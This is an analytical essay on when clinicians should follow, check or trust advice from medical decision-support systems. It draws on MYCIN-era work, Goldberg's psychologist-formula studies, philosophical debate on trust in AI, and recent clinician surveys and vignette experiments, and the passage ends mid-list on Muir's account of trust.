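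A check that misses some mistakes is worth much less. Suppose the advice is correct 80 per cent of the time, *L* is nine times *G* and *K* is still a fifth of *G*. Even if the doctor never rejected a correct recommendation, they would have to catch two-thirds of the wrong ones to break even.

### How much error medicine can tolerate

In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) tried to explain why few if any programs were acting as consultants to physicians after decades of predictions that they would. Researchers had done the pioneering work on rule-based systems with clinical problems in mind, but nearly all the successes had come in other tasks, such as finding faults in telephone lines, planning maintenance for power stations and configuring computers. These tasks were narrow, and the programs were useful even though they made mistakes. A telephone company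 can tolerate a missed fault more easily than a doctor can tolerate misdiagnosing a seriously ill patient.

This natural defence of demanding a near-perfect record leaves out the doctor's own mistakes. A seriously ill patient has more to lose from wrong advice, but also more to gain from correct advice that prevents a misdiagnosis. If both *G* and *L* double, *L*/(*G* + *L*) stays the same. The evaluators of MYCIN's meningitis prescriptions rejected many of them, but they rejected those of Stanford's own specialists at least as often.

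Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile, so the seriousness of medicine is a better reason to check advice than to refuse it. Ten minutes is a long time to spend checking the choice of a cough medicine, but very little for a case of meningitis.

Schwartz and his co-authors were more convincing about why reliability was hard to achieve. The builder of a rule-based system had to anticipate how each rule would interact with every other, and new rules often interfered with old ones in unexpected ways. Programs that matched a patient's findings against stored profiles of diseases might do well on typical patients, but they had trouble when a disease appeared in an unusual form or changed over time, and they could not account for how one disease altered the signs of another.

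A system whose advice is beneficial on average can still harm one group of patients. Suppose *L* is again nine times *G*, and a hospital reviews 1,000 cases in which a system's advice differed from the doctors' plans. The advice was correct for 873 of 900 ordinary patients and 60 of 100 transplant patients, or 93 per cent overall. Following it every time would have done more good than harm, but would have harmed the transplant patients as a group. The hospital would have nearly doubled the net benefit by not using the system for them.

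So a good enough average can justify following a system's advice when the doctor has nothing else to go on, even if the advice is not reliably appropriate. But a hospital that considers only the average may be using the system on patients it harms, and it can sometimes make a system reliable by using it for fewer kinds of patient. The few practical uses of rule-based systems that Schwartz and colleagues identified in 1987 were narrow in this way. They included evaluating lung-function tests and interpreting electrophoresis, a laboratory technique that separates proteins.

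### Advice that is cheap to check

The claim that checking advice takes as much effort as deciding was roughly true of MYCIN's prescriptions, but much other advice is easier to check. For example, a doctor who sees a warning about a penicillin allergy can look at the record or ask the patient.

Schwartz and colleagues recommended two modest uses for the programs of their day. INTERNIST, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine, could list diseases that might explain a patient's findings. The lists were usually too long to narrow the diagnosis much, but they helped doctors check that they had overlooked nothing. A program could also comment on a doctor's existing plan, which is much easier than producing one. Either way, the doctor begins with a plan and loses little by dismissing a bad suggestion. If the loss from dismissing a useless suggestion is one ninety-ninth of the gain from a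 useful one, a suggestion needs only a 1 per cent chance of being useful to break even.

*Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* describes a trial of such a system. Junior hospital doctors recorded their diagnoses and plans for a sick child, read the program's suggestions, and recorded any changes they wanted to make. Across 104 cases, the average score for the quality of their diagnostic work rose by 6.9 points. They spent a median of 1 minute 38 seconds on the advice, including the time to record changes and fill in a satisfaction survey.

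The trial supports the claim that doctors can assess advice quickly, but its evidence of benefit is weaker. Scores for the doctors' plans rose by only 1.5 points on average, so longer or better lists of diagnoses did not change those plans much. The trial compared each doctor's first and second attempts, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case again. Doctors also looked at the advice on only 177 of the 595 occasions when they tried to use the system.

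Accuracy is an odd standard for diagnostic reminders. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, which used simulated cases, counted an error of omission when a doctor left out any diagnosis that a panel of two paediatricians considered essential to a safe assessment. A suggestion can prevent such an error even if the child turns out to have something else. Reminding a doctor about meningitis is appropriate when a child is feverish and drowsy, even though most children who prompt the reminder will not have it.

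The effort needed to check a suggestion also depends on who checks it. A paediatrician can dismiss an implausible childhood disease in seconds, while a surgeon asking about a subject outside surgery may need to look it up. Ruling out a suggestion may also require a blood test or a scan, in which case a useless suggestion is no longer a negligible burden. A single answer from a language model can contain some claims that are quick to check and others that are slow. A doctor can look up a dose in a minute, but may need an hour with the original paper to decide whether a trial's result applies to the patient.

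### The clinician as a filter

Reminder systems depend on doctors to keep the good suggestions and discard the bad ones. Relying on doctors in this way gained support as researchers gave up on programs that would diagnose a case by themselves. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) described how, while working on INTERNIST and its successor, Quick Medical Reference, they came to believe that doctors' lack of interest was partly due to an overambitious model of what a diagnostic program should do. Their title implies that in this model the doctor presented a case and waited for the answer.

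Miller proposed in 1996 that a system be judged by "whether the user plus the system is better than the unaided user" at a specified task (quoted in Berner, 2003, *Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*). Evaluators who took this approach compared doctors' diagnoses before and after consulting a program, and put less weight on how well the program did alone. If doctors filter its suggestions well, the program doesn't need to be very accurate.

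A system that gives unreliable advice may still be useful, because recognising an answer is often easier than thinking of it. A doctor who has forgotten about a rare disease may see at once that it fits the patient when a program lists it. A program that listed the right disease in only 40 of 100 difficult cases could be very useful to doctors who recognised it each time and ignored the other 60 lists.

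Rejecting bad advice may take knowledge that the doctor lacks. A doctor who doesn't know which antibiotics reach the spinal fluid cannot easily tell when the system recommends one that doesn't. Clinicians do sometimes follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, so an evaluation has to measure how well they filter advice rather than assume that they filter it well. Miller's test measures this, at least in principle, but Berner found that researchers still disagreed about how to apply it seven years later. The paediatric trial illustrates the problem, since doctors using the system did clearly better at listing diagnoses but only slightly better at planning what to do.

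Schwartz and his co-authors also thought it unreasonable for a physician to rely on a program's record if the program could not explain its conclusions, because any consultant must justify advice to the doctor responsible for the patient. Explanations can make advice quicker to check. If a program recommends a drug because the patient has healthy kidneys, a doctor who knows the kidneys are failing can reject the recommendation immediately. But when an explanation ends in something the doctor cannot judge, as MYCIN's did with its certainty factors, the doctor can rely only on the system's record.

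### Value without good advice, and good advice without value

It seems almost true by definition that advice helps only if it changes a decision. Reassurance can change a decision too, as when a doctor stops ordering tests because the system's advice matches the diagnosis.

A system can still be useful for reasons unrelated to its advice, although these are not reasons to follow that advice. ONCOCIN, the Stanford chemotherapy program, printed a summary of each patient's condition before the clinic opened. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes how it afterwards printed progress notes for the doctor to sign, a list of tests to order and the date of the next visit. A doctor who overruled every treatment it proposed would still have saved some paperwork. The INTERNIST database was also potentially useful as a reference work, because it gave figures for how often each finding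 occurred in a disease, where textbooks used words such as "frequently".

Shortliffe's editorial "Good Advice is Not Enough" raises the opposite problem. Its title is compatible with the argument, which holds that good advice is necessary for a system to be worth having, but not that it is sufficient. The team's plan for testing expert systems reflected this. Developers would first test the quality of the decisions, and only then whether the intended users would accept the program. If a program passed the first test but failed the second, they could attribute the failure to things like the wording of its questions or the design of the terminal.

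Consulting a system can take more time than its advice is worth, even when the advice is excellent. Suppose a consultation takes half an hour, as MYCIN's sometimes did, and the advice improves the plan for one patient in ten. Doctors would then spend five hours on consultations for each patient whose plan improved. ONCOCIN largely avoided this extra time by replacing existing paperwork.

Language models have removed much of this obstacle. A doctor can type a question in ordinary prose and get an answer in seconds, without entering 43 facts. The quality of the advice therefore matters more, because inconvenience no longer keeps doctors from using a system that gives poor advice.

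### Why consistency has some value of its own

Advice must be consistent to be reliably appropriate. Psychologists found that consistency alone could improve decisions, even when a system contained no knowledge that its users lacked.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) analysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients who already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only each patient's profile of scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated it from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the ratings they were based on.

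The explanation is that people are not perfectly consistent. They get tired, bored or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on another day. A formula keeps the psychologist's general approach and removes the fluctuations. It also removes any shrewd exceptions that the psychologist makes, so whether the formula does better depends on which matters more. In simplified form, Goldberg's equation is:

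psychologist's accuracy = (formula's accuracy × how closely the psychologist follows the formula) + contribution of well-judged exceptions.

Accuracy here means the correlation with the true diagnosis, which is 1 for perfect ratings and 0 for useless ones. The formulas scored 0.31 on average, and the psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.77 with their own formulas. If every departure from the formula had been random, the psychologists would have scored 0.31 × 0.77, or about 0.24. They averaged 0.28, so some of their exceptions were well judged, but too few to make up for the inconsistency.

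The improvement held up when Goldberg tested the formulas on new cases. Formulas built from only a tenth of the profiles beat the psychologists on the remaining nine-tenths in 72 per cent of comparisons. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a score of 0.35, though few hospitals could ask 29 people to judge every patient. Fitting a formula to these averages did not improve them, as one would expect if random variation was the problem, because averaging had already removed most of it.

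Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, gave a reason to doubt that this explanation was complete. He argued that formulas with random weights could also outperform human judges, provided each piece of evidence counted in the right direction. If so, a formula's advantage depends little on which judge it copies, and much of it may come from adding up relevant evidence the same way every time. MYCIN's decisions were similarly insensitive to the exact values of its certainty factors.

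The benefit of consistency was also small. Consistently imitating the psychologists' judgments raised the average score from 0.28 to 0.31, whereas a simple formula based on how the questionnaire scores related to actual diagnoses of psychosis reached 0.44.

In Goldberg's equation, following a formula more closely improves accuracy only if the formula's own accuracy is above zero, and makes it worse if the formula's accuracy is below zero. In one of his seven groups of patients, the worst formula scored −0.11, meaning its ratings tended slightly in the wrong direction. A person who followed that formula only some of the time would have done less harm than a computer that always followed it.

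Averaging the opinions of several experts does not solve this problem if they share a mistake. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing, that a formula fitted to judges who share misconceptions will reproduce those misconceptions. Suppose a hospital builds a system from the past decisions of doctors who all tended to prescribe antibiotics for viral coughs. The doctors sometimes did not prescribe them, which spared some patients an unnecessary drug, but the system will recommend them every time. Modern systems can also be consistently wrong. Gemma 2, for example, tended to choose the same wrong answer however a question was worded.

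### How far "only" survives

Taken literally, the claim is false. A system can be worth having because it saves paperwork or lists possible diagnoses that a doctor can quickly dismiss if they are wrong. Advice that clinicians follow without checking can also do more good than harm on average, even if it is bad for some kinds of patient.

A narrower claim is much harder to reject. For a given kind of patient and recommendation, clinicians should follow a system's advice unchecked only if it is correct more than *L*/(*G* + *L*) of the time when it differs from what they would have done. If they do check the advice, the system must improve their decisions enough to justify the time they spend on it. Consistency helps to meet either requirement only when the advice is consistently good.

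The narrower claim is still hard to test. Nobody knows *G* and *L* exactly, and people will disagree about how to weigh a missed infection against a needless drug, though a rough ratio is often enough to show whether a system is anywhere near the threshold. Researchers also need to know how often the system is right when it disagrees with clinicians, which a published accuracy figure is not enough to show. To measure this, they must record what clinicians intend to do before showing them the advice, as the paediatric trial did. They also need many disagreements, because a system with a 90 per cent chance of being right in each one has about a one-in-twenty chance of being right 29 times in a row.

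Advice counts as checked only if clinicians check it, whatever the designers intended. A doctor who has checked fifty recommendations and found them all sound may reasonably accept the next one without checking. From then on, the advice has to meet the stricter standard for unchecked advice, even if the hospital approved the system on the assumption that doctors would check everything.

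## What trust in an advisory system is, and how clinicians come to have it

If a doctor stops checking a system's recommendations because the last fifty were sound, the doctor has come to trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a colleague or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's advice. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but a clinician can show either without the other.

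### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the second step in a four-step sequence they took from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Experience and information give a person beliefs, and those beliefs produce an attitude. The attitude leads to an intention, which the person acts on if circumstances allow. For example, a nurse may believe that a sepsis score identified most of the patients on her ward who became septic last month. She therefore trusts the score, meaning that she expects it to help her notice the next case. She intends to examine any patient it flags within ten minutes, but if three other patients need her at the time, she may not get there for an hour.

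A Stanford physician in the 1970s could have trusted MYCIN without relying on it. The physician might have thought its advice on meningitis was as good as a specialist's, but would still have had to find a free terminal and perhaps spend an hour on the session. Lee and See mention that people may lack the time to use a machine they trust, or that the effort may outweigh the benefit.

Doctors can also rely on a system without trusting it, by acting on advice they expect to be wrong. A doctor who thinks an infection alert has only a one-in-five chance of being right may still be right to prescribe antibiotics, because missing an infection can do much more harm than prescribing them needlessly.

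A hospital therefore can't tell whether doctors trust a system just from records showing that they follow nine alerts in ten, or whether they use it just from a survey in which most say they trust it. Some researchers add to the confusion by defining trust to include a willingness to act on the advice, which is an intention in Lee and See's chain.

### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for any attitude to a machine. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. He compares two cases. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do so again so that he can burgle it. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, and he is confident that Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years, will help him when the pain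 gets worse. Both men depend on someone else's behaviour, but it would be strange to say that Stan trusts Jane.

Hatherley draws on several accounts of trust to explain what Stan's attitude lacks. Russell Hardin holds that I trust you only if I believe that you take my interests into account because they are mine. For Annette Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, "as distinct from their dependable habits". Jane has no good will towards Stan's burglary, and an AI system has none towards anyone because it has no motives. Hardin wrote that he might rely heavily on an automaton programmed to serve his interests, but would not trust it in the usual sense.

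A further argument draws on accounts in which relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging that they ought to do it. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust takes on a duty and deserves blame for neglecting it. If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, it makes little sense to blame the system, and people would instead hold its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. Hatherley concludes that we can trust an AI system only in the sense that we can trust the sun to rise.

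Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, argue that we should not assume trust is a relation between humans. For them, trusting a medical AI system means relying on it while doing little to monitor or control the features that make it trustworthy. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, argues that a medical AI system could be trustworthy on at least one philosophical account of trust between agents. *Intentional machines* defends trust in medical AI by arguing that such systems express intentions, though technology mediates them. It divides trust into reliability, competence and intentions.

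This dispute is partly about words. Lee and See's definition of trust requires an expectation of help but no good will, so Hatherley could accept everything they say about trust and call it "confident reliance" instead. Whichever term is used, whether a doctor should follow a particular recommendation depends on how often such advice is right and on what the patient stands to gain or lose.

Good will matters when a case is unlike any the adviser has handled before. A conscientious consultant puzzled by a patient may read up on the problem, call a colleague or admit to not knowing. A doctor can expect this without having seen the consultant do it, because the consultant cares what happens to the patient. A program's good record on ordinary cases gives no such assurance about unusual ones. For that, somebody must have built the program to recognise unusual cases and tested whether it does.

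Hatherley himself worries about patients. He argues that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will end up depending on something that cannot return their trust. This seems less convincing. He accepts that a system would do little damage if doctors used it like a stethoscope, as one more tool whose output they interpret. Even a doctor who deferred to a system on every diagnosis would still have to notice when it lacked an important fact, discuss the options and look after the patient when treatment failed. Brendan could reasonably trust Dr Smith to do those things. The argument is stronger if a hospital replaces the doctor with the system.

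### Where confidence comes from

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies from 2021 to 2024 and found eight themes: transparency, training, ease of use, consistent and accurate performance, validation, ethics, human-centred design, and the clinician's control over the system. These themes are broad, and because 19 of the studies used semi-structured interviews, the review cannot show how much each one matters. The specific reasons for confidence in those studies are more useful, and include using the system over time, recommendations from colleagues, randomised trials, understanding how the system reaches its conclusions, and finding that it agrees with one's own judgement.

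Several of these reasons also came up in interviews with clinicians at two American hospitals. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Jessica Schwartz, Maureen George and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant about CONCERN, a system that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate. Nurses chart differently when they are worried about a patient, so CONCERN analyses the content and frequency of their notes, how often they record vital signs and comment on them, and which medicines they give. It then shows a green, yellow or red circle beside the patient's name. The clinicians had used it for one to six months. They knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have made their comments more favourable.

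The clinicians judged CONCERN's accuracy mainly by comparing its predictions with their own impressions of their patients. None asked for an accuracy figure, though they agreed when prompted that one would help.

Colleagues' stories were persuasive too. One physician said that hearing how someone had caught a deteriorating patient early would carry "a lot of weight". Such stories let a doctor learn from more cases, because ten colleagues see far more patients than one does. But they are a poor sample, because a doctor is more likely to tell colleagues about a dramatic rescue than about forty yellow circles that turned out not to matter.

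Another physician would have been more inclined to use the system after reading a peer-reviewed study of it. A good validation study has an advantage over every other source of confidence here because it can show how often the system's predictions were right in a large number of patients whose outcomes are known. However, those patients are not the clinician's own and may differ from them. A third physician pointed out that results from a system developed using only intensive-care patients might not apply on an ordinary ward.

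Understanding how CONCERN worked could raise or lower trust. A physician whose training had taught him or her to "trust your nurses" liked the idea of a system built on nurses' concerns. A nurse was doubtful because she wrote one note at the end of each shift whether or not anything had happened, so the frequency of notes told her little. Both were drawing sensible conclusions about how accurate the system was likely to be, but neither argument could settle how often it was right. When the researchers asked how they would determine whether CONCERN was accurate, some clinicians answered that they would want to understand it better. (Whether explanations actually help clinicians to make better decisions is another matter.)

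Inconsistency is one of the few faults that clinicians can notice without knowing the right answer. *Bridging the Gap*, a review of how hospitals introduce advisory systems, describes interviews with 24 radiologists, junior physicians, managers and data scientists in Dutch radiology about software that assesses bone maturity from X-rays of children's hands. Inconsistent technical performance was one of the things that hindered the software's adoption. Consistency removes one reason for distrust, but it gives clinicians little reason to trust a system, because a system can be consistently wrong.

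### Agreement with one's own opinion

In the CONCERN interviews, clinicians trusted the system more when its colour matched their view of the patient and less when it did not. Agreement with a clinician's own view is a poor test of how good the system is, but clinicians naturally use it because that view is immediately available.

If a doctor answers 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a program that is never wrong will agree with the doctor 85 per cent of the time, while a program that copies the doctor's opinions will always agree. If the doctor judged the programs by agreement, the copy would seem better, even though its advice could never improve a decision. The perfect program would be marked down only when the doctor was wrong, which is when its advice could have helped the patient.

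Agreement is also likely when most patients are well. If a nurse is worried about five patients in a hundred, a circle that is always green will match her opinion of the other 95. She would learn more about the system by looking only at the patients she was worried about and those whose circle was yellow or red.

Doctors can learn something about a system's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, a doctor who is right 85 per cent of the time will agree with a system that is right 90 per cent of the time on 78 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and with a coin toss on 50 per cent. After a few dozen cases, the doctor could tell the two apart. But agreement is least informative on the questions for which doctors most need advice, because their own answers are least reliable there. Outside their own specialty, the same doctor might be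 right only 60 per cent of the time, and would then agree with the system on 58 per cent of questions and with the coin toss on 50 per cent. A doctor whose own opinion was no better than a coin toss would agree with every system half the time and learn nothing from it.

The assumption that mistakes are unrelated also often fails, because the system works from facts that clinicians supply. CONCERN is an extreme case because its predictions come from what nurses record. Some nurses said they had changed their charting, or would change it, to make the score reflect their own impression of the patient. If a nurse does this and then sees a red circle, the result mostly reflects her own impression and so adds little independent support for it.

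Some clinicians handled disagreement better. One nurse occasionally had a patient who seemed sick all day without turning red, but did not see this as a reason to dismiss the system. A physician found that a yellow circle had appeared only because the patient needed a lot of charting for other reasons, but was still glad to have been prompted to look. These clinicians treated CONCERN as one piece of information among many, so a wrong colour did little harm. It is harder to take this attitude towards a system that recommends a treatment.

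### Waiting for the outcome

Clinicians would learn more by comparing the advice with what happened to the patient, but they often find that out late or not at all. A doctor who restarts a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer may send the patient home the next day. If the patient bleeds again two weeks later and goes to another hospital, the doctor may never hear of it.

Even a known outcome can be ambiguous, because the doctor sees only the result of the care the patient received. If a doctor responds to a red circle and the patient recovers, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the doctor may have prevented a cardiac arrest. If the doctor rejects a recommendation and the patient does well, the recommended treatment might have worked just as well.

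Suppose a doctor asks a system for advice twice a week and learns in a quarter of cases whether the advice was right. After a year, the doctor will know 26 outcomes. On average, a system that is right 95 per cent of the time would make one or two mistakes in those cases, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time would make two or three. With numbers this small, the doctor could easily see more mistakes from the better system. The doctor would need several years to tell them apart, and the software might have changed by then.

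A group of clinicians can learn from experience much faster than any one of them if somebody keeps the records. A hospital that pooled the outcomes known to fifty such doctors would have 1,300 of them in a year. It could expect about 65 mistakes from the better system and 130 from the worse one, an obvious difference. The hospital would still need to check that it was not counting only the patients who came back.

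This may help explain why agreement matters so much to clinicians. In the first six months with a system, a nurse or doctor forms hundreds of opinions but learns relatively few clear outcomes, so their own opinion is the only thing they can compare its advice with every day.

### What clinicians say they want

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what they would demand of a computer consultant. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were on Stanford's faculty or practised nearby, and 41 per cent of that group returned the questionnaire. The physicians rated 15 possible demands, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

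A system's ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with an average score of 1.42. Being available at any time and place scored 1.14. Never making a mistake in planning treatment scored −0.25, and never making a wrong diagnosis −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a system that performed as well as a human expert and could explain its advice, but would reject one that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate.

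The first half of this is plausible, and it fits what happened when specialists marked one another's prescriptions in the MYCIN evaluations. But the survey is weaker evidence that explanation matters more than accuracy, because the only demands about accuracy it listed were for perfection. A doctor who thinks it unreasonable to ask that a program never misdiagnose anyone may still insist that it be right 95 per cent of the time, and no item allowed them to say so. Most of these physicians had also never had the chance to reject a dogmatic program that was usually right.

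Clinicians still want explanations. In early 2025, Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency medicine (*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 2026). All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79 per cent agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increased their trust in it. Only 47 per cent agreed that AI gives reliable insights.

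The survey also asked whether respondents would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient. For a stable patient on a ward, 43 of the 57 (75 per cent) said they would, somewhat or strongly. This fell to 47 per cent for a ward patient who was deteriorating, and to 44 per cent both for a critically ill patient in intensive care and for an emergency patient whose problem nobody had yet identified. The three lower figures are too close together to show that trust keeps falling as patients get sicker.

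The drop isn't obviously justified, since sicker patients also have more to gain from correct advice. A clinician might still have good reason to be wary, because the system may be less accurate for patients whose condition is changing quickly, especially if their records are out of date, and there may be less time to correct a mistake. But the question described no particular system, so the answers cannot reflect any system's record. Only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice.

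In interviews, five of the same clinicians, all physicians or advanced practice providers, considered how AI might help with a man in septic shock. They saw little use for it in choosing his first fluids and antibiotics, where they would follow a protocol, and were more open to it in harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise his blood pressure. Five people are too few to prove anything, but their answers make sense, because advice is worth more to someone who doesn't already know what to do. A clinician may therefore be least willing to trust a system with the sickest patients, yet want its advice most when treating one.

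An emergency physician described their attitude as "trust, but verify", and a nurse reported trusting AI "50%" and still going through the reasoning. Both may trust the system to some extent in Lee and See's sense, but someone who verifies everything hardly trusts it at all under the definition Ferrario and colleagues propose. Verifying is sensible, but clinicians who intend to do it may not be able to on a busy shift.

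### Trust after mistakes

Surveys cannot show what clinicians do when a system they are using turns out to be wrong. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) cites several experiments in which people used automated advice repeatedly. In one, by Yang and colleagues, users adjusted their trust after each interaction and reacted especially strongly to failures. Kahr and colleagues found that trust grew when people kept receiving advice from a highly accurate model. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust was hard to rebuild after a bad start and sometimes fell even as the system became more reliable.

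Choudhury and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. They recruited the participants through a paid online panel in August and September 2025 and did not verify their credentials. Each participant read 21 short, fictional cases of common adult illnesses, each with a diagnosis and recommendation presented as coming from an AI system. GPT-4 had drafted the material, and a physician had reviewed it. Ten of the recommendations were correct, and the other 11 were deliberately wrong.

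Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation. On the same screen, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they would be to act on it. The average of the three ratings was the study's measure of trust, although in Lee and See's terms it combines an attitude with a belief and an intention. Participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct only after they had rated it. They gained ten points for accepting a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, and lost ten points otherwise.

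Two sets of cases, each given to 34 people, began with four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones. In the first set, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the first four cases and dropped to 3.56 on the fifth. In the second set, it started at 4.80 and was 3.54 on the fifth. Participants gave their ratings before they knew that the recommendation was wrong, so they must have lowered them because of something in the case or the advice itself.

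Over the whole experiment, trust fell by 0.056 of a point per case in the first group, or roughly one point in total, and did not fall in the second. Both groups saw 11 mistakes, so the number of mistakes cannot explain the difference. The groups saw different cases, and the mistakes came in a different order after the eighth case. The second group also had only 45 seconds to answer and included more people with over ten years' experience. Any of these factors might be responsible.

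Seeing mistakes did not make participants reject correct advice wholesale. By the seventeenth case they had seen at least seven wrong recommendations, yet 53 of the 68 (78 per cent) accepted the correct one they were then given, compared with an acceptance rate of 84 per cent for correct recommendations overall. There is also no sign that they became better at catching errors. Twenty-eight of the 68 (41 per cent) accepted the first wrong recommendation, and participants accepted 346 of the 680 later ones (51 per cent), though the first may have been easier to spot. Still, these clinicians did not show the strong reaction to failure that Yang and colleagues reported, at least in a game where a mistake lost them ten points.

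### Less trust in wrong advice, but frequent acceptance

Overall, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones (112 of 680). The second figure is probably a little high, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers from the timed group as rejections. Without those answers, participants accepted 52 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13 per cent of the correct ones.

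By the researchers' count, the participants made the right decision about 66 per cent of the time. Rejecting every recommendation would have been right 52 per cent of the time, and accepting every one 48 per cent. The participants trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 of a point less than correct ones, after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and cases. Choudhury and colleagues take the results to mean that people do not always reject advice they have little trust in.

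That is true, but the results may not show much of a gap between trust and behaviour. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical nurse in the first group rated their trust in correct recommendations on the easier cases at about 4.8 and in wrong ones at about 4.0, which is the middle of the scale. If participants accepted whatever they rated above the middle and rejected the rest, they would have accepted roughly half of the wrong recommendations, and they did accept about half. Their behaviour might have followed their trust quite closely, and the real problem might have been that much of the wrong advice looked trustworthy to them. Testing this would require comparing each person's rating of a recommendation with the same person's decision about it, and the researchers did not report that comparison.

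The two explanations call for different remedies. Nurses who sense that advice is wrong but accept it anyway may need more time or authority to refuse it. Those changes will achieve little for nurses who cannot tell that the advice is wrong, who need better information about the case or a more accurate system.

The figure of one half is not a reliable estimate for hospital wards. The recommendations were wrong more often than right, which no hospital should tolerate in a real system, and the participants could not examine a patient, order a test or ask a colleague. Most were nurses, who do not usually choose a diagnosis and treatment alone. But the participants accepted wrong advice even though they received immediate, clear feedback after every case, which clinicians almost never get.

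In the experiment, participants' prior trust in AI had no clear association with their trust in the individual recommendations. Their wish to use AI in their practice was a better predictor. A hospital that surveys its staff on whether they trust AI in general may therefore learn little about how they will respond to a particular warning.

Participants trusted recommendations about half a point less on cases they found difficult. In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was smaller on those cases and larger among participants with more than ten years' experience. This is what one would expect if participants were comparing the advice with their own opinion. Their own opinion was less reliable on hard cases, so it was less help in telling good advice from bad.

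## Errors that can be foreseen and errors that cannot

A clinician whose own opinion is unreliable on a hard case may still have good reason to doubt the advice if the patient belongs to a group for which the system is often wrong. Knowing where a system fails makes it more useful without making it more accurate. Two equally accurate systems can therefore differ greatly in how much they help.

### Equal accuracy, unequal value

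Suppose two systems advise on the same 1,000 patients, and each is right for 900 of them. A clinician deciding alone would be right for 800. One system, the patterned one, is wrong for all 100 pregnant patients and right for everyone else. The other, the scattered one, is wrong for 100 patients who have nothing visible in common.

A clinician who knows about the pattern can follow the patterned system for the 900 patients who are not pregnant and be right every time. For the 100 pregnant patients, the clinician ignores the advice, decides alone and is right for 80 of them, which brings the total to 980 right decisions out of 1,000.

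With the scattered system, the clinician's best strategy is to follow the advice every time, which gives 900 right decisions. Disagreement is only weak evidence that the system is wrong. If the questions are yes-or-no and the clinician and the system make unrelated mistakes, they will disagree on 260 patients, and the system will be right on 180 of them. A scattered system would need to be 98 per cent accurate to produce as many right decisions as the patterned one does at 90 per cent.

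The advantage shrinks if the clinician often fails to recognise the group, and early pregnancy is easy to miss. A clinician who notices only 50 of the 100 pregnancies will get 40 of those 50 patients right and follow wrong advice for the other 50, so the total falls to 940.

These figures assume that the clinician is as accurate with pregnant patients as with others, never mistakes another patient for a pregnant one, and is not swayed by advice they have decided to ignore. They also treat every wrong decision as equally bad. A clinician with little experience of pregnancy might be right for only 50 of the 100 pregnant patients, which would give a total of 950 correct decisions.

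The least realistic assumption is that the system is always wrong inside the group. If it were, and the question had only two answers, the clinician could reverse the advice for that group and get all 1,000 cases right. More often, a system is less accurate for some patients than for others. The table keeps the number of errors at 100 but spreads them over larger groups, and the clinician still decides alone for everyone in the group.

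| Patients in the group | System's accuracy in the group | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 980 |
| 200 | 50% | 960 |
| 300 | 67% | 940 |
| 500 | 80% | 900 |

In the last row the clinician and the system are equally accurate within the group, so the clinician gains nothing by recognising it. In a still larger group, setting the system's advice aside would do harm. Knowing that a system does worse with, say, older patients therefore helps only if the clinician is more accurate than the system with those patients.

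A hospital can switch off the advice for such a group, as with the transplant patients earlier, but only if the patients' records show that they belong to it. A doctor may know that a patient is pregnant, or has stopped taking her tablets, before anyone has entered this in her record.

### Muir's account of trust

The arithmetic shows that foreseeable errors are worth having, but not whether people trust a machine more for being foreseeable. In papers of 1987 and 1994, Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in a machine grows much as trust between people does. She took her three elements from work on close relationships by the psychologist John Rempel and colleagues. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, summarises them as follows:

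- Predictability is the perceived consistency of what the machine does in a given situation.
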